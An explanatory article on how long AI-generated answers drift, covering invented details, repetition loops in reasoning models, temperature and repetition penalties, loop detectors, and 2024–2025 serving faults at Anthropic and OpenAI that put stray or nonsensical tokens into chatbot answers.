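# Warning signs that a long AI-generated answer is going wrong, and whether reviewers notice them

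## What drift within a long answer is

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can drift within an answer, meaning that the answer becomes less coherent, relevant or truthful as it gets longer. Some forms of drift are easy to see, such as repeated passages or a sudden switch to another language. Others, such as a made-up name or date, look like good text.

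The specimen below is a constructed one, far shorter than a real case. The request was for a brief history of the Eiffel Tower.

> The Eiffel Tower stands on the Champ de Mars in Paris. Gustave Eiffel's company built it between 1887 and 1889 for the World's Fair. It remained the tallest structure in the world until 1930. In 1911 the engineer Henri Vasseur replaced 214 of its girders after a storm. Visitors can reach three levels. The tower has three levels for visitors. There are three levels that visitors can reach. To renew a passport, bring two photographs and proof of address.

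The first three sentences are true. Henri Vasseur and his 214 girders are a late invented detail, which is a specific but false or unsupported statement that appears after a stretch of sound text. The sentences about the three levels begin a repetition loop, in which the model keeps producing the same or nearly the same text. The passport advice is a topic shift, a sudden move to a subject, language or line of reasoning that neither the request nor the preceding text explains. Most people would probably notice the passport advice, but the sentence about the girders is harder to catch because it is worded like the true ones before it.

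### One token at a time

Language models write in tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. In the Claude models a token comes to about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a page from the company that develops them. At each step the model takes in the request together with everything it has written so far and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and the cycle starts again. The probability of a whole answer y to a request x is therefore a product of single steps:

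p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Every factor depends on all the tokens before it. Once the sentence about Vasseur is written, it becomes part of the input for the next sentence, just as the true statements do, and the basic procedure has no step for deleting it. In *Know When To Stop*, a study of drift in generated biographies, Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) point out that models that predict token by token start without a fixed text structure. They connect this with difficulty maintaining the larger structure of a text and too much focus on how each sentence fits its neighbours.

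That description needs some qualification for newer systems, many of which write out their reasoning before the answer and can draft a plan there. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) mention such reasoning for Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, and say that developers do not see its text unless they ask for a summary. However, the model still generates the reasoning one token at a time, just as it does the answer.

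Models can also write very long answers now. Claude Haiku 5.5 can output up to 128,000 tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists the same limit for its leading model. At 3.5 characters per token, that is roughly 450,000 characters, about the length of a novel. The biographies that Spataru and colleagues examined averaged 255 tokens. Findings from texts that short may not apply to an answer several hundred times as long.

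How the software picks a token from the list of probabilities depends on a setting, the temperature. The web tutorial *Temperature* takes the phrase "The cat sat on the" and shows "mat" with a probability of 52%, "floor" with 25% and "couch" with 13%. Behind such percentages stand raw scores, one for each token. The software divides every score z by the temperature T before it converts the scores into probabilities:

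pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A small T stretches the gaps between the scores and a large T squeezes them together. Neo4j's *GenAI and GraphRAG*, a course from a database company, gives figures for three candidate words, which fit raw scores one point apart:

| Temperature | "spaceman" | "toy" | "friend" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1.0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2.0 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

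Temperature changes the probabilities of the candidate tokens but not their ranking. Greedy decoding is the limiting case, in which the software always picks the most probable token. A temperature of zero comes close to this, but Anthropic warns that identical requests can still produce different answers.

Developers associate extremes of temperature with two of the signs. Cohere, a company that develops language models, advises its customers that a model that repeats itself may have too low a temperature, and that one that goes off topic or produces nonsense has too high a temperature. This is a vendor's rule of thumb, although Spataru and colleagues also found that greedy decoding tended to make their biographies more repetitive. The rule is of limited use to someone reading an answer, because chat users seldom know the temperature. Developers are also losing control of it. Real Python,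 a programming tutorial site, reports that Anthropic's interface rejects any value other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

### Facts and what to check them against

A hallucination is generated content that is false or that the source given to the model does not support. Researchers disagree about what the term covers. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces how the definition shifted as models moved from narrow tasks to open-ended writing, and notes that the choice of definition affects what a test measures. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) argues for a stricter definition, in which a hallucination is a conflict with the training data or with the text in the request. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023, and a user asks in late 2024 which city hosted the latest Summer Olympics. The model answers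 Tokyo. This is wrong, since Paris hosted the Games in 2024, but it is not a hallucination under the strict definition because it agrees with what the model learned. The distinction helps developers, who fix missing knowledge and invention in different ways. A reader cannot inspect the training data and needs to know whether the statement is true, so the broad definition is more practical for reviewing an answer.

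Sentences are too coarse a unit for measuring how much of an answer is wrong. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in short biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore broke each text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. The girder sentence above contains several: somebody replaced girders, this happened in 1911, there were 214 of them, the engineer's name was Henri Vasseur, and a storm came first. A ChatGPT biography of about 155 words contained some 35 atomic facts on average, and a complete check would have to cover every one.

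Factual precision is the share of an answer's atomic facts that outside sources support. Using Wikipedia as the source, Min and colleagues measured 58% for the version of ChatGPT available at the time. The figure is out of date for current models, but the method is still used, and two of its properties affect how to interpret the results.

The first is that "supported" means supported by Wikipedia, so a fact that Wikipedia does not mention counts against the model even if it is true. Min and colleagues examined 30 facts labeled unsupported from Perplexity, a system that combines a language model with web search. For seven of them, the evidence was what a whole page left out. Another three were mistakes by the human annotators, and in one case Wikipedia was wrong.

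Precision also favors short answers, since an answer with just five safe facts scores 100%. *FactCorrector* (2026), a paper on repairing long answers, uses the same precision formula but also measures recall as S / K, capped at 1, where K is a chosen number of supported facts. If K is 20, the answer with five safe facts has a recall of 25%.

Precision suits answers that the model writes from memory. The usual standard for summaries and replies about a supplied document is faithfulness, which is the degree to which the document supports the text. A sentence can meet one standard and fail the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998. That answer is unfaithful, even though it is correct. Copying 2001 would have been faithful but wrong. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing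 and Machine Translation?* (2025) treats an inconsistency with the source as a failure of faithfulness whether or not the statement is true.

The two situations call for different checks. With a document at hand, the reviewer only has to find the passage that supports each statement, and a statement without one fails. Bang and colleagues describe errors of this kind as generally easy to verify. When a model answers from memory, the supporting evidence could be anywhere, so the reviewer has to decide which outside source to trust and when to stop looking. Bang and colleagues give the example of a request for information about Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookstore in Hong Kong. If a model describes the store's collection of novels, the reviewer has to establish that the store does not exist.

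### Other things people call drift

Engineers who run a model for months use "drift" to mean a change over time in the model's behaviour or in the data it receives. An update may change its reply to a familiar question, or users may start asking about events that its training data does not cover. The engineers are comparing the model at different dates, and each answer could still be consistent from beginning to end. *The Wording Effect* (2026) uses the word in one of several other ways, for changes in a model's test score when the questions are reworded.

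*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) defines response drift as any departure of an answer from a reference that experts have validated. Each of 47 volunteers put 62 open-ended questions to ten systems through the ordinary chat windows and rated the replies from 1 to 5 against the reference, for a total of 29,140 ratings. The paper's percentages are easy to misread. Each rating r is converted to a deviation of (5 − r) / 4, so a 5 counts as 0% and a 1 as 100%. Eight systems, including ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, had deviations between 78% and 81%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 47% and Gemini 3 Flash 49%.

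These figures are not error rates. Aledhari and colleagues stress that an open question can have several good answers, and that a correct reply may be rated poorly if its structure or emphasis differs from the reference. Ratings given at random would produce a deviation of 50%, so a value near 80% for eight leading systems is hard to interpret as a measure of quality. The volunteers had also collected the replies themselves before the rating stage, so removing the systems' names may not have fully concealed which system wrote each reply. Each rating covers a whole reply, so the study cannot show whether the last paragraph was worse than the first.

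Drift within one answer is a difference between its later parts and its earlier ones. The most useful definition comes from Spataru and colleagues, who in 2024 described semantic drift as text moving away from the requested subject, with "a growing deterioration in relevance, coherence, or truthfulness". Their examples concern the rapper Iggy Azalea. A biography loses coherence, which covers clarity, logical flow and self-consistency, if it says she was born in 1990 and, a sentence later, in 1989. It loses relevance if it goes on to state that Mariah Carey and Eminem are singers, and truthfulness if it calls her mixtape *Ignorant Art* an album. They also devised a score for how cleanly an answer divides into a correct part and an incorrect one.

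The signs in the Eiffel Tower example fit this scheme fairly well. The invented girders are a loss of truthfulness, and the passport advice is a loss of relevance. Repetition is also a loss of relevance, since the definition includes redundant content, though a long loop destroys the logical flow as well. The fit is imperfect because "growing deterioration" suggests a gradual process, while a topic shift can occur between one word and the next. Spataru and colleagues label the true but irrelevant statement about Mariah Carey as false, so their accuracy figures count some digressions as errors.

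*Projected Autoregression* (2026), an experiment with a model that generates text in a continuous space, gives some reason to doubt that the signs of drift appear together. A visible sign may therefore not warn of a hidden one.

It counts made-up expert citations of the form "Dr. X, director of Y" separately from repetition. An ordinary model with greedy decoding produced 0.09 such citations per 100 words, compared with 0.53 for one variant of the new method. The proposed explanation is that the ordinary model got stuck in loops before it reached the citations. If so, its lower rate doesn't show that its answers were better.

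Others have looked for drift inside the model. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) compares the internal state of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, at different points in a long text with its state at the start. By 10,000 tokens the similarity had fallen to about 0.34, and the paper associates low values with repetition and degraded content. But we should expect some fall even in a good answer, because a text in several sections should move on from its opening. Readers also can't see these internal states.

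### When a sign is worth having

The practical value of any of these signs depends on how well it predicts error and whether people notice it. Even if every reader notices that an answer has begun repeating itself, the repetition may reveal little about whether the preceding paragraphs are true. An invented date is itself an error, but it doesn't warn readers who overlook it.

Judging warning signs and reviewers requires the same two measures. The hit rate is the share of errors they catch, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound statements they flag. Neither means much alone, since a reviewer who flags every sentence has both a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 100%.

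Spataru and colleagues cut each biography at its drift point, the position that best separates a part where most facts are correct from a part where most are incorrect. The cut removed 92% of the incorrect facts and 58% of the correct ones, which are the hit rate and the false alarm rate if everything after the cut counts as flagged. Finding the drift point required knowing which facts were correct, so a reader without that knowledge could not make the same cut.

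How useful a flag is also depends on the base rate, the share of statements that are wrong to begin with. In those biographies, written by the 2023 model LLaMa2-70B, it was about 55%. Out of 1,000 facts, the cut therefore removes about 510 wrong ones and 259 right ones, so two thirds of the removed facts are wrong. If a better model had a base rate of 5% and the other two rates stayed the same, the cut would remove 46 wrong facts and 551 right ones, and only about one in thirteen flagged facts would be wrong.

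## Repetition: why reasoning models get stuck in loops

Repetition loops are the easiest sign of drift to define precisely enough for software to detect. Severe loops now occur mainly in reasoning models, whose written working (often called a chain of thought) can run to tens of thousands of tokens, leaving plenty of room for a loop.

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine open reasoning models 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. They collected 20 responses per problem from each model at each of six temperatures, with a limit of 30,000 tokens per response. They counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 consecutive words or word pieces (a 30-gram) appeared in it at least 20 times.

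With greedy decoding, all nine models looped on some problems. Smaller models did so more often. A version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) looped in 76% of its responses, compared with 37% for the 32-billion version. Both were made by distillation, in which developers train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. Another student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop about as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping.

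Most of these models also looped more on harder problems, so a loop is some evidence that the problem was hard for the model. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the 20 easiest. The exception was Phi-4-reasoning, which looped more on easy problems. It often found and presented the answer, then kept repeating a sentence about producing the answer in plain text.

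### An easy step outweighs a useful one

A model working through a proof may reach a point where it can either take the next logical step or restate something it has already established. Restating is easy to learn, but the next logical step depends on the problem, and a weak model may be unable to tell it from several plausible alternatives. Pipis and colleagues use a short proposition to show what training does in this situation.

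There are n kinds of context, all equally common in the training data. In each of them the teacher takes the easy step with probability p, and the one hard step that is correct for that context with probability 1 − p. The student cannot tell the contexts apart, so it must use the same probabilities in all of them: q₀ for the easy step and q₁ to qₙ for the hard ones. Training minimises the average loss

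L = −p · log q₀ − ((1 − p) / n) · (log q₁ + … + log qₙ)

Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the minimum is at q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p) / n. The easy step keeps its full probability p, and the remaining 1 − p is split equally among the n hard steps.

If p = 0.3 and n = 5, the teacher assigns 0.70 to the correct step and 0.30 to the easy step, so greedy decoding moves the proof forward. The student also assigns 0.30 to the easy step, but it divides the remaining 0.70 among five hard steps it can't tell apart, so each gets 0.14. Greedy decoding now picks the easy step, and will pick it again if that step leads back to the same decision. Three indistinguishable options would be enough to cause this, since 0.70 / 3 is about 0.23. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion, but the division of probability explains it without assuming the model has any attitude to risk.

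They tested the idea by training a small model from scratch to find paths through a diagram. The starting point leads to a junction with five branches, only one of which ends at the goal. The training paths moved toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3, as in the calculation above. With greedy decoding, the model often shuttled between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.48% of tests, although picking a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%. Shortening the branches made the right choice easier to learn, and the loops disappeared.

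Pipis and colleagues retrained these small models after a reader pointed out a software error, and some of their observations changed. The figures here are the corrected ones. The error did not affect the results for the nine open models.

### The same mistake at the same point

Loops can also arise when no option is especially hard to learn. In a second version of the diagram task, the training paths followed a random one of the five branches to its end and started again if the goal was not there. A model that learned this perfectly would give each branch a probability of 0.20. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off, and the errors tended to persist. The most probable branch stayed the same from one visit to the junction to the next 80% of the time. Under greedy decoding, the model went down its most-visited branch an average of about 12 times per test and reached the goal in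 only 44% of tests.

At least part of the persistence must come from what the model had learned rather than from copying its own earlier choice. The second most probable branch also stayed the same in 60% of cases, even though greedy decoding never selects it.

OpenThinker3-1.5B also got stuck in a loop when it had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It correctly worked out that the digits in the odd positions must add up to 18, as must those in the even positions. It then set the last digit aside but still required the other seven to add up to 36, which would make the last digit zero. After reaching this contradiction, it went back and repeated the same steps to the same contradiction five more times.

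The teacher, QwQ-32B, took over at the first contradiction and repaired the mistake in all five attempts. Later in the same response, the student fell into another loop while listing combinations of digits. When the teacher took over there, all five of its greedy continuations got stuck. Pipis and colleagues suggest that the confused text it had to continue may have contributed. If so, asking a stronger model to finish a text that is already looping may not help.

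### How repetition feeds on itself

Each repetition becomes part of the model's input and tends to make the next one more likely. In two looping responses from OpenThinker3-1.5B, the probability of the top token rose toward 1 after the final loop began. In the diagram task, when just one training example in a thousand was a pure loop, the probability of jumping back to the start climbed toward 1 as a loop continued. Without those examples, it stayed roughly constant.

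Researchers knew about loops well before reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues credit Holtzman and colleagues with bringing wide attention to "neural text degeneration" in 2020, in models such as GPT-2. Holtzman's group found that low-temperature sampling could produce generic, repetitive text, and that a model's confidence grew as a loop continued. Others then tried to train models not to repeat themselves. In 2023, Li and colleagues linked repetition in a model's output to repetition in its training data. Loops became less severe as training data improved and models grew, but they returned with reasoning models, possibly because the texts used to teach reasoning are full of backtracking and restatement.

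Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. In *Circular Reasoning*, they found that these weights concentrate on the very beginning of the text and the most recent tokens. Once the recent tokens all repeat one another, the model has little else to draw on.

*LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with software that detects a loop and deletes the repeated stretch from the stored calculations that the model reuses at each step. On prompts designed to cause loops, two small models looped in 93.5% to 100% of runs without the software and in 1.3% to 2.7% with it. This is fairly strong evidence that the repeated text keeps the loop going, at least in models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters.

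### Rewording comes before copying

A loop can start with sentences that are not identical. In the clearest example from the study by Pipis and colleagues, the letters A to L are paired at random to form six two-letter words. The letters within each word are in alphabetical order, and so are the six words. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G.

OpenThinker3-1.5B first restated the problem and correctly calculated the number of pairings. It then wrote, also correctly, that each word consists of its two letters in alphabetical order. It repeated this point three times in different words, without adding anything new, first using C and D as an example, then in general terms, and then by writing that the word "is determined by the two letters".

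The model left this topic and observed that the last word is the largest of the six. That helped a little, but the model then restated the question in terms of the largest word, the last word and the maximum word without using the observation. Next it turned to the pairs that include G and noted that G is the seventh letter. Within a few sentences it was again explaining that the letters in a word are sorted. Its sentences grew more alike until it was repeating the same one, and the loop never ended. The model missed that no pair can consist of two letters from H to L, because such a word would come after the one with G.

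A reader could have caught this at the second explanation of how to form a word, which added nothing, before any long passage had appeared twice. Checking whether each paragraph adds a new fact, case or inference can reveal this kind of repetition even when the wording changes.

Duan and colleagues found the same order of events in two other models. They grouped sentences by the model's internal state as it wrote them, and the text began to cycle through the same few groups before any sentence repeated word for word. As a loop approached, the text also contained many words such as "But", "Wait" and "Maybe", often in remarks that the model could not solve the problem but might try again.

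They turned this into an early warning. For each sentence i, their software computes a score xᵢ that is higher when the internal state resembles a loop, and keeps a running total:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here r is the average score in normal text, so the total grows only while scores are above that average. An alarm sounds when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences. Across eight models, the hit rate ranged from 64% to 76% and the false alarm rate from 24% to 34%. Successful alarms came an average of 37 to 51 sentences before the copying started.

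About half of the test responses contained loops. If only one in a hundred had, a hit rate of 74% and a false alarm rate of 24% would mean that only about one alarm in 33 was correct. Readers looking for the visible signs would have the same problem, because good reasoning also includes "wait" and second attempts.

### Tight loops, doom looping and circular reasoning

Papers from 2026 name several forms of repetition. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Google's open Gemma 4 models for long factual lists, such as every episode of a television series. In a tight loop, the model repeats a short phrase word for word until it reaches the length limit. In a soft loop, the model keeps the list format but repeats the same entry. When asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model gave 47 mostly correct names, then wrote "Volans"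 for the remaining 41, with the numbering intact.

The 41 copies in this list are worthless, but the names before them were mostly right. A loop like this one indicates where the model ran into trouble and is weak evidence that the text before it is wrong.

Doom looping is slower. The model spends thousands of tokens revising the same uncertain fact and never settles it. The largest Gemma model did this with the title of an episode of *The Wire*: it proposed "The Detail", rejected it, remarked that it was looping, and promised to list the titles correctly. Some of these texts ended in a tight loop, while others kept finding new ways to start over. Lazaridis and colleagues suspect that the model lacks the fact it is looking for, although their experiments do not establish this. (Some models have the opposite fault and abandon a line of reasoning too soon.)

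Circular reasoning usually means assuming what one sets out to prove, but Duan and colleagues use the term for a loop in which text already written serves as the reason for writing it again. They distinguish statement loops, which repeat sentences, from numerical loops, which repeat digits. Lazaridis and colleagues consider doom looping similar to circular reasoning. The main practical difference is that Duan and colleagues count a statement loop only once sentences recur, whereas doom looping can continue without exact repetition.

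Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks, to provoke both kinds of loop. Some tasks require long calculations, such as a square root to hundreds of decimal places, and others are puzzles with many dependent steps, such as the Tower of Hanoi. Xu and colleagues use the same name for a different benchmark, so the two papers' LoopBench figures are not comparable.

### What temperature and penalties can do

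Raising the temperature is the usual remedy, and it does reduce looping. In the models that Pipis and colleagues tested, loops largely disappeared at higher temperatures. The example with p = 0.3 and n = 5 shows why this is only a partial solution. These are the student's probabilities after the temperature formula has been applied:

| Temperature | Easy step | Correct hard step | Four wrong hard steps together |
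|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 30% | 14% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 23% | 15% | 62% |

A higher temperature gets the model out of the loop, but usually by making it take a wrong step. The chance of the correct step never exceeds one in six, because all six options become equally likely at very high temperatures. The model may still succeed if it can recognise a wrong turn and try again, though this makes the text longer. When the training paths in the diagram task included some wrong branches, the model reached the goal in about 72% of tests at a temperature of 1. Its paths averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect student. Where the learning errors were small, as in the version with five equally good branches, accuracy rose to about 99% and the paths were no longer than they should be.

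Real models show the same limitation. Pipis and colleagues cut the response about the letter pairs just before its final loop and had both the student and the teacher continue it 50 times. At a temperature of 0.7, one of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's contained a key insight. At 1.0, the counts were eight and 32. GPT-5 made these judgements, so the exact counts may be off. Duan and colleagues report that numerical loops persisted even at a temperature of 1.0.

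A repetition penalty works differently. It lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, and a value of 1.0 leaves them unchanged. Lazaridis and colleagues tried a penalty of 1.15 on the two larger Gemma models, using three difficult list prompts. They also tried switching off about a thousand of the largest model's internal units that seemed to promote loops. For that model, each row below covers 48 responses:

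| Setting | Tight loop | Soft loop | Endless self-correction | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 24 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| Penalty of 1.15 | 4 | 9 | 17 | 18 |
| Units switched off | 10 | 2 | 26 | 10 |

The penalty removed most of the tight loops, but only two more responses finished. Many of the others became soft loops or endless self-correction, which is harder to detect. The penalty helped the second-largest model more, raising its finished responses from 14 to 29.

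Stronger penalties can damage good text. One of the smaller Gemma models had to write a long Rust program that correctly repeats the command `writeln!` many times. At a penalty of 1.30, the model began to use `writable!`, which does not exist, and at least 20 of its 30 programs were corrupted. The same setting turned "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". The largest model's programs were undamaged, so the side effects depend on the model and the task.

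### Harmless repetition and what software can count

The Rust example shows that much repetition is correct. A report's closing summary restates its main points, a contract uses "the Tenant" every time because a synonym might suggest a different person, and a song returns to its refrain after each verse. The repetition in these cases serves a purpose, and new material usually comes between the repeated words. In a loop, every copy but one can be deleted without losing information.

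Software that counts repeats has to allow for legitimate repetition. Pipis and colleagues also tried a looser criterion, a run of 10 words or word pieces that appears at least 10 times, and the measured looping rate of QwQ-32B rose from 4% to 49%. They inspected responses that only the looser criterion had flagged and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that needed the same mathematical expression repeatedly.

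Other methods measure the text as a whole. Xu and colleagues calculate the share of distinct tokens and how much a standard compression program can shrink the text. A sentence of 12 tokens repeated 100 times contains at most 12 distinct tokens out of 1,200, or 1%. They classify a response as a loop if the distinct share is 20% or less, the compressed text is at most 12% of its original length, and the response has nearly reached its length limit. They acknowledge that they may miss text that repeats the same meaning in different words.

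Lazaridis and colleagues checked their detector against people who read 81 responses without knowing its results. The detector caught 36 of the 44 responses that the readers judged repetitive (82%) and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 37. The eight it missed contained repeated blocks that were long or varied in wording. Elsewhere, it flagged complete, correct lists of constellations because the model had checked the end of the alphabet with lines such as "X: (none)" and "Y: (none)".

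Software can therefore search for exact copies, leaving people to look for reworded repetition. People will not always agree on it. In the same audit, the initial human judgements differed on 12 of the 81 responses, and a third judgement settled those cases.

### Small open models and commercial ones

The high looping rates come mostly from small open models under conditions that favour loops, such as greedy decoding. Duan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a mild repetition penalty, and found loops in 6.67% of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses to AIME 2025. Pipis and colleagues measured 37% with greedy decoding. The two groups define loops differently, so the settings may explain only part of the gap.

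The studies also disagree about whether a model's size affects looping. Duan and colleagues report no significant link. Yet in their own LoopBench results, the looping rate for the distilled Qwen family falls from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 56% at 14 billion and 50% at 32 billion, which agrees with Pipis and colleagues. The rate for another family, Qwen3, stayed near 30% at every size. Size probably matters within some families, but training can matter more. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1 looped in only 15% of its responses.

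Commercial models looped less often. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of the LoopBench tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3%. Nearly all of these were numerical loops, and each model produced a statement loop on about 2 of the 700 tasks. Neither looped on AIME 2025 or on 200 graduate-level questions from other fields. Some other commercial models looped on between 12% and 23% of the LoopBench tasks.

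These models date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently. Someone reviewing ordinary answers from a leading chatbot will probably rarely see a long verbatim loop. If the product hides the model's reasoning, the user may notice a loop there only as a long wait or an answer that breaks off.

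## Abrupt shifts of topic or language: faults in deployed chatbots

A topic shift can come from the software and hardware that run a model as well as from the model itself. In late August 2025, some people who wrote to Claude in English received answers with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces these characters to a wrong setting on some of the company's servers. Two other faults overlapped with this one, which made all three harder to diagnose:

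| Fault | Effect | Models | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Ordinary requests went to servers set up for inputs of up to a million tokens, and the answers got worse | Sonnet 4 | From August 5; fix complete by September 18 |
| Corrupted output | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; obvious syntax errors in code | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | August 25–28; August 25–September 2 |
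| Faulty token selection | The most probable token sometimes dropped out | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From late August; removed from Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and from Opus 3 on September 12 |

The misrouting initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change in how the company spread its traffic then raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. These percentages don't apply to the foreign-character fault, for which Anthropic mentions only "a small subset of users".

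### How a wrong token gets into fluent text

Before picking a token, many services discard the least likely candidates. Top-p sampling does this by keeping only the most probable tokens, until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999 at Anthropic. In an English bread recipe, the Thai greeting สวัสดี would normally be far too unlikely to be kept. The server fault occasionally gave such a token a high probability, so top-p sampling did not filter it out.

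The token selection fault did the reverse and could remove the most probable word. Suppose a model has written "The capital of Australia is" and gives Canberra a probability of 96%, Sydney 3% and Melbourne 1%. If the fault removes Canberra, the other two are rescaled to 75% and 25%. The answer would be wrong but fluent, and nothing in its wording would reveal the fault. This example is invented, and Anthropic does not report a case like it.

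The cause was a bug in a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable tokens. An earlier workaround had hidden it. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the top token occasionally disappeared at a temperature of zero, and they added the workaround. They later traced that problem to two parts of the calculation that could rank different tokens first because one used 16-bit numbers and the other 32-bit numbers. In August 2025, they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the bug in the shortcut. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on the model's configuration and on how many requests the hardware was processing together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

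ChatGPT failed more dramatically on February 20, 2024. Gizmodo reported that users were posting screenshots of "wild, nonsensical answers". According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an attempted improvement had introduced a bug into the step that chooses the numbers standing for tokens. The chosen numbers were slightly wrong, so the resulting words made no sense together. The error was in the programs that run the model's calculations on graphics chips, and it appeared only in certain hardware configurations.

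Anthropic found that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a sentence can continue normally after a stray Thai word. If wrong tokens keep coming, the model has less and less sensible text to build on. That may be why ChatGPT's answers became incoherent, although OpenAI did not publish what share of the tokens were wrong.

Even a rare fault of this kind matters more in a long answer. If each token has an independent chance f of going wrong, the chance of at least one wrong token in an answer of n tokens is

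1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If each token independently has a one in 100,000 chance of a fault, the chance of at least one fault is about 0.3% for a biography of 255 tokens, 10% for an answer of 10,000 tokens and 72% for one of 128,000. Real faults tend to cluster on particular servers, so these figures only illustrate the effect of length.

### Why a stray word is worth reporting

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, spot checks and an initial release to a small group. These checks missed the faults users were reporting, partly because the model recovered well from them. A stray word in the middle of an answer may not affect a benchmark score if the final result is still correct.

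Users began to complain in early August, but at first their reports looked like the usual variation in feedback. The faults also caused different symptoms on different platforms, and many users saw no problem. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. When a user deleted the Thai word and carried on without reporting it, the engineers never saw the example.

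Anthropic took eight days to reverse the change that caused the foreign characters, even though any reader of English could recognise the symptom. By contrast, when ChatGPT gave nonsense answers, OpenAI's status page listed the problem as identified seven minutes after listing it as under investigation, and ChatGPT was working normally the next day. Reports of answers that are entirely nonsense are probably easier to distinguish from ordinary complaints. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters, but still asks users to report odd answers with the thumbs-down button or, in Claude Code, the `/bug` command.

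A public notice may not show whether a fault caused an abrupt shift. Anthropic's status entry *Model output quality* (2025) describes degraded quality in general terms, and it did not list Opus 3 until September 12, more than two weeks after the faulty code went live.

The fault that put foreign words into answers also caused syntax errors in code, so in principle it could have replaced a digit or a name, which a reader would be much less likely to notice. A foreign word does not show that the surrounding statements are false, but getting a new answer is safer than editing out the visible damage. A clean second answer does not prove that the rest of the first was sound, because these faults come and go. Asking for a correction in the same conversation is not always enough, because in the misrouting case follow-up messages were likely to reach the same wrong server.

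Neither company published the number of factual errors in the affected answers, so a sudden language switch has no known hit rate or false alarm rate as a warning of other errors.

### When the fault is in the model

The same symptom can have a different cause. TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V3.1-Terminus model with improved stability* (2025) reported that a new model version from the Chinese company DeepSeek mixed Chinese and English less often and produced fewer character errors. According to DeepSeek, users had reported both problems.

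To remedy the faults, Anthropic reversed a change on its servers, whereas DeepSeek released an updated model. DeepSeek does not give a cause, but its remedy suggests that the model had learned to mix languages. A learned fault is present in every copy of a model, wherever it runs, but Claude's foreign characters did not appear on third-party platforms that offered the same models.

A reader usually can't tell from one answer whether the service or the model is at fault. The service is the more likely cause if many people notice the problem on the same day and it later disappears, while a problem that persists across providers more likely comes from the model. Ordinary benchmarks may not reveal either kind of fault. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the older DeepSeek model scored 84.8 and its replacement scored 85.0.

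### Reasoning models that change course too early

Reasoning models can also jump to a new line of reasoning before working out a promising one. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this "underthinking".

To count the switches, the researchers read responses from the open model QwQ-32B-Preview and collected phrases that signal a new approach, such as "alternatively". They then used another model, Llama-3.3-70B, to find these phrases in each response and decide whether each marked a real change or was just a stylistic habit. Each stretch between real changes counted as one thought. The test questions covered competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

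Wrong answers had about 5.2 times as many switches between thoughts as right ones but only 3.25 times as many tokens, so the average thought was roughly a third shorter. In two models that do not write out long reasoning, right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length.

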